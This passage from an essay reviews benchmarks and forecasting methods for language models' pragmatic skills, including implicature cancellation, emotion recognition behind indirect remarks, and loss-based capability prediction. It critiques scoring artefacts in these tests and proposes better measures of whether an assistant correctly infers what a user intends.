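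Another difficulty is that a researcher can only build a function vector from prompts that the model answers correctly, so the method can't be used to study an ability the model doesn't have yet. The model must also get those answers by doing the task, since a vector built from a model that always outputs "no" would only represent that tendency.

The approach could still be useful for pragmatics. Someone could build vectors for many kinds of indirect remark in a fully trained model and check whether the vector for irony is more similar to the one for indirect requests than to the one for "some" used to imply "not all". This would test for shared causes without relying on evidence from children.

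### Forecasts from training loss and from other benchmarks

Forecasters have more established tools than a developmental sequence. They usually start with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers can forecast loss fairly well from the size of the model and the amount of training, but predicting a particular ability from loss is harder. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. But the same review also describes a finding that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

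That condition is hard to meet when comparing models from different companies. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance a lot without any change in pretraining. Post-training roughly halved one model's rate of pragmatic readings of "some", and a forecast from pretraining loss would have missed most of that change.

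Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law directly from training budget to benchmark accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does not assume that accuracy follows a particular formula, because accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on some. It trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve.

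I think this last approach suits pragmatics best, because a model's score on interpreting "some" can fall as well as rise. But it requires earlier scores on the task being predicted, so the company would still have to test irony.

The company might instead be able to infer an irony score from tests that other people have already run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90 percent of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. When they hid scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. For 27 newly released models, each with five known scores, it was 4.8 points.

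These predictions are accurate enough to tell roughly how a new model will do on a familiar kind of test, but too coarse to establish the order in which pragmatic skills emerge. GPT-4o scored only 3 points higher on indirect requests than on irony once its prompt included a summary of Grice, and half of the predictions are off by more than 4.6 points. The scores also come mostly from maths, coding, tool use and knowledge, so it is uncertain whether two numbers would capture pragmatics as well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable score doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails.

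### Implicatures that the speaker takes back

In real conversations, people hint at things and then change or withdraw the hint. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built their test around this. It has 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that cancels it:

- 46 are the phone-call remarks with "some".
- 31 come from Wall Street Journal articles.
- 144 come from invented two-line conversations. Asked "Do you need help with anything?", someone answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, then adds that Cai must have gotten around to it by now.
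- 50 come from longer stretches of real phone calls. "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speakers golf near home, until one of them says that the house is taking up their time.

A model counts as recognizing an implicature if it assigns a higher probability to "true" than to "false" for the implied statement. It counts as recognizing the cancellation if the probability of "true" then drops. The table shows the percentages for the 50 items from real conversations. A model succeeds on both if it gets both right on the same item.

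| | Implicature | Cancellation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 56 | 56 | 28 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 46 | 64 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, with thinking | 42 | 84 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4, with thinking | 44 | 36 | 34 |
| People | 78 | 92 | 72 |

The paper highlights Llama's 60 percent as the best result on implicatures among the largest models, but some small models did better. Gemma's score falls as the model gets bigger, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking turned off scored 78 percent, matching people.

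Small models probably don't understand phone calls better than large ones. The right answer was always "true", and without seeing the conversation, the smallest Gemma accepted 92 percent of the implied statements and the largest accepted 56 percent. Seeing the conversation made both less likely to accept the statement. The scores therefore reflect how readily a model agrees more than how well it follows a hint. A forecaster who extrapolated Gemma's curve would predict that the next, larger version will understand people even less.

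GPT-5.4's low cancellation score has a different problem. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues could read exact probabilities from the open models, but they had to ask GPT each question ten times and count the answers. If GPT-5.4 said "false" all ten times before the cancellation, its count of "true" answers was already zero and couldn't fall, so the item was scored as a failure. An open model's probability nearly always moves slightly up or down, so it would get about half of the items right by chance.

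The same limitation affects the finding that GPT-5.4 was better at keeping a belief than at changing it, because a strengthening remark can't raise a count that is already ten out of ten. The model kept its answer after an irrelevant remark 96 percent of the time, but shifted in the right direction after a cancelling or strengthening remark only 32 percent of the time.

The evidence that models still have trouble with natural conversation is better where this problem doesn't arise. Even when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking did not reach human accuracy. And people managed both steps on 72 percent of the natural items, well above any model in the test. (The human figures come from ratings on a seven-point scale, which the researchers adjusted for each person's average, so the comparison is approximate.)

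The paper tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, plus GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The newest dates from March 2026.

### Emotions behind indirect remarks

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell how a speaker feels, which would matter to the company with the sarcastic customers. It uses 300 short scenarios covering five kinds of indirect remark: sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection. In one, a programmer's mistake wipes out most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." The model has to pick the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight, so guessing would score 12.5 percent.

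The best of seven models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 25 percent. Chun and colleagues compare this with "human majority agreement" of 54 percent, which is not a human score on the same test. Three students labelled each scenario, and the 54 percent is the share of scenarios on which exactly two of them agreed (163 of 300). All three agreed on 43 scenarios, and all three disagreed on 94.

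On average, a student's answer matched the official one 61 percent of the time. This overstates human performance, because each student's vote helped decide the official answer. Each scenario has three pairs of students, and the two students in a pair agreed in (43 × 3 + 163)/900, or 32 percent, of cases. A person whose vote hadn't counted would probably match the official answer between 32 and 61 percent of the time. The models are still behind, but the gap may be much smaller than the difference between 25 and 54.

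Some of the remaining gap comes from formatting, because answers that the software couldn't read counted as wrong. It couldn't read 28 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers and 37 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Among its readable answers, GPT-5-mini was right about 26 percent of the time, slightly more often than Llama.

Models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15 percent, although the students agreed more on sarcastic remarks than on any other kind. A model can understand the teammate's sarcasm and still answer "anger" when all three students chose "sadness", so the low score doesn't establish that irony comes last, as it does in the child order. Ten times, a model gave "sarcasm" as the emotion, so it had evidently noticed the irony, but the scoring converted its answer to "disgust".

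The other models were DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the paper reports no retest on newer ones. Qwen2.5, by far the smallest of those whose size is public, scored slightly higher than Claude. With 300 scenarios the difference could easily be chance, but it is another reason not to use the scores to rank how well models understand people.

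### Requests that leave something out

In both tests, a model judges someone else's words. An assistant more often has to act on a request, which is often incomplete. For example, a user might write "Clean up this spreadsheet" without saying whether to delete the duplicate rows or just fix the formatting. The earlier conversation sometimes makes clear which the user wants, but when only the user knows, the assistant has to ask.

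The usual tests of relevance, "some" and irony don't measure whether a model recognizes when it can't tell what a user wants. Each story contains everything needed to reach the intended answer, and the model gets no credit for saying that it can't tell. A model could therefore pass all three tests and still delete spreadsheet rows that the user wanted to keep. A model could also be poor at judging sarcasm but very good at helping with spreadsheets, because it had learned to check before doing anything irreversible.

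### What to measure instead of a child timetable

The most useful predictor of a future model's irony score is probably how earlier models in its family scored on the same items in the same format. Forecasters should correct those scores for guessing and record the probability each model assigns to each answer as well as its accuracy. They should plot separate curves for base models, post-trained models and different thinking lengths. They should also test each new release, because a change in post-training can alter a trend that looked steady.

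Every item should come with a version that calls for the opposite answer. For "some", the speaker has checked everything in one version and only a few things in the other. For irony, the lunch was bad in one and good in the other. For hints, the speaker cancels the implicature in one and strengthens it in the other. The score is how much the model's answer changes between the two versions, so always agreeing or always saying "no" can't raise it.

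Whether relevance and "some" help to predict irony is something a forecaster can check directly, with enough models. One prediction uses only general ability, for instance the average of several unrelated benchmarks and the release date. Another adds the relevance and "some" scores. The value of the supposed sequence is

ΔMSE = MSE(general ability) − MSE(general ability, relevance and "some"),

where MSE is the average squared error on models that played no part in fitting the predictions. If ΔMSE is close to zero, the earlier abilities add nothing. Indirect requests deserve a separate trial as a predictor, because they go together with irony in people.

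For intent in general, the company should use its own customers' messages and ask the customers what they meant. It should measure how often the assistant acts on a wrong guess, how often it asks a question that the conversation had already answered, and how serious each mistake is. A needless question about a spreadsheet wastes a few seconds, while deleted rows may be gone for good, so a single accuracy figure that counts both equally would be a poor basis for deciding when to let the assistant work alone.
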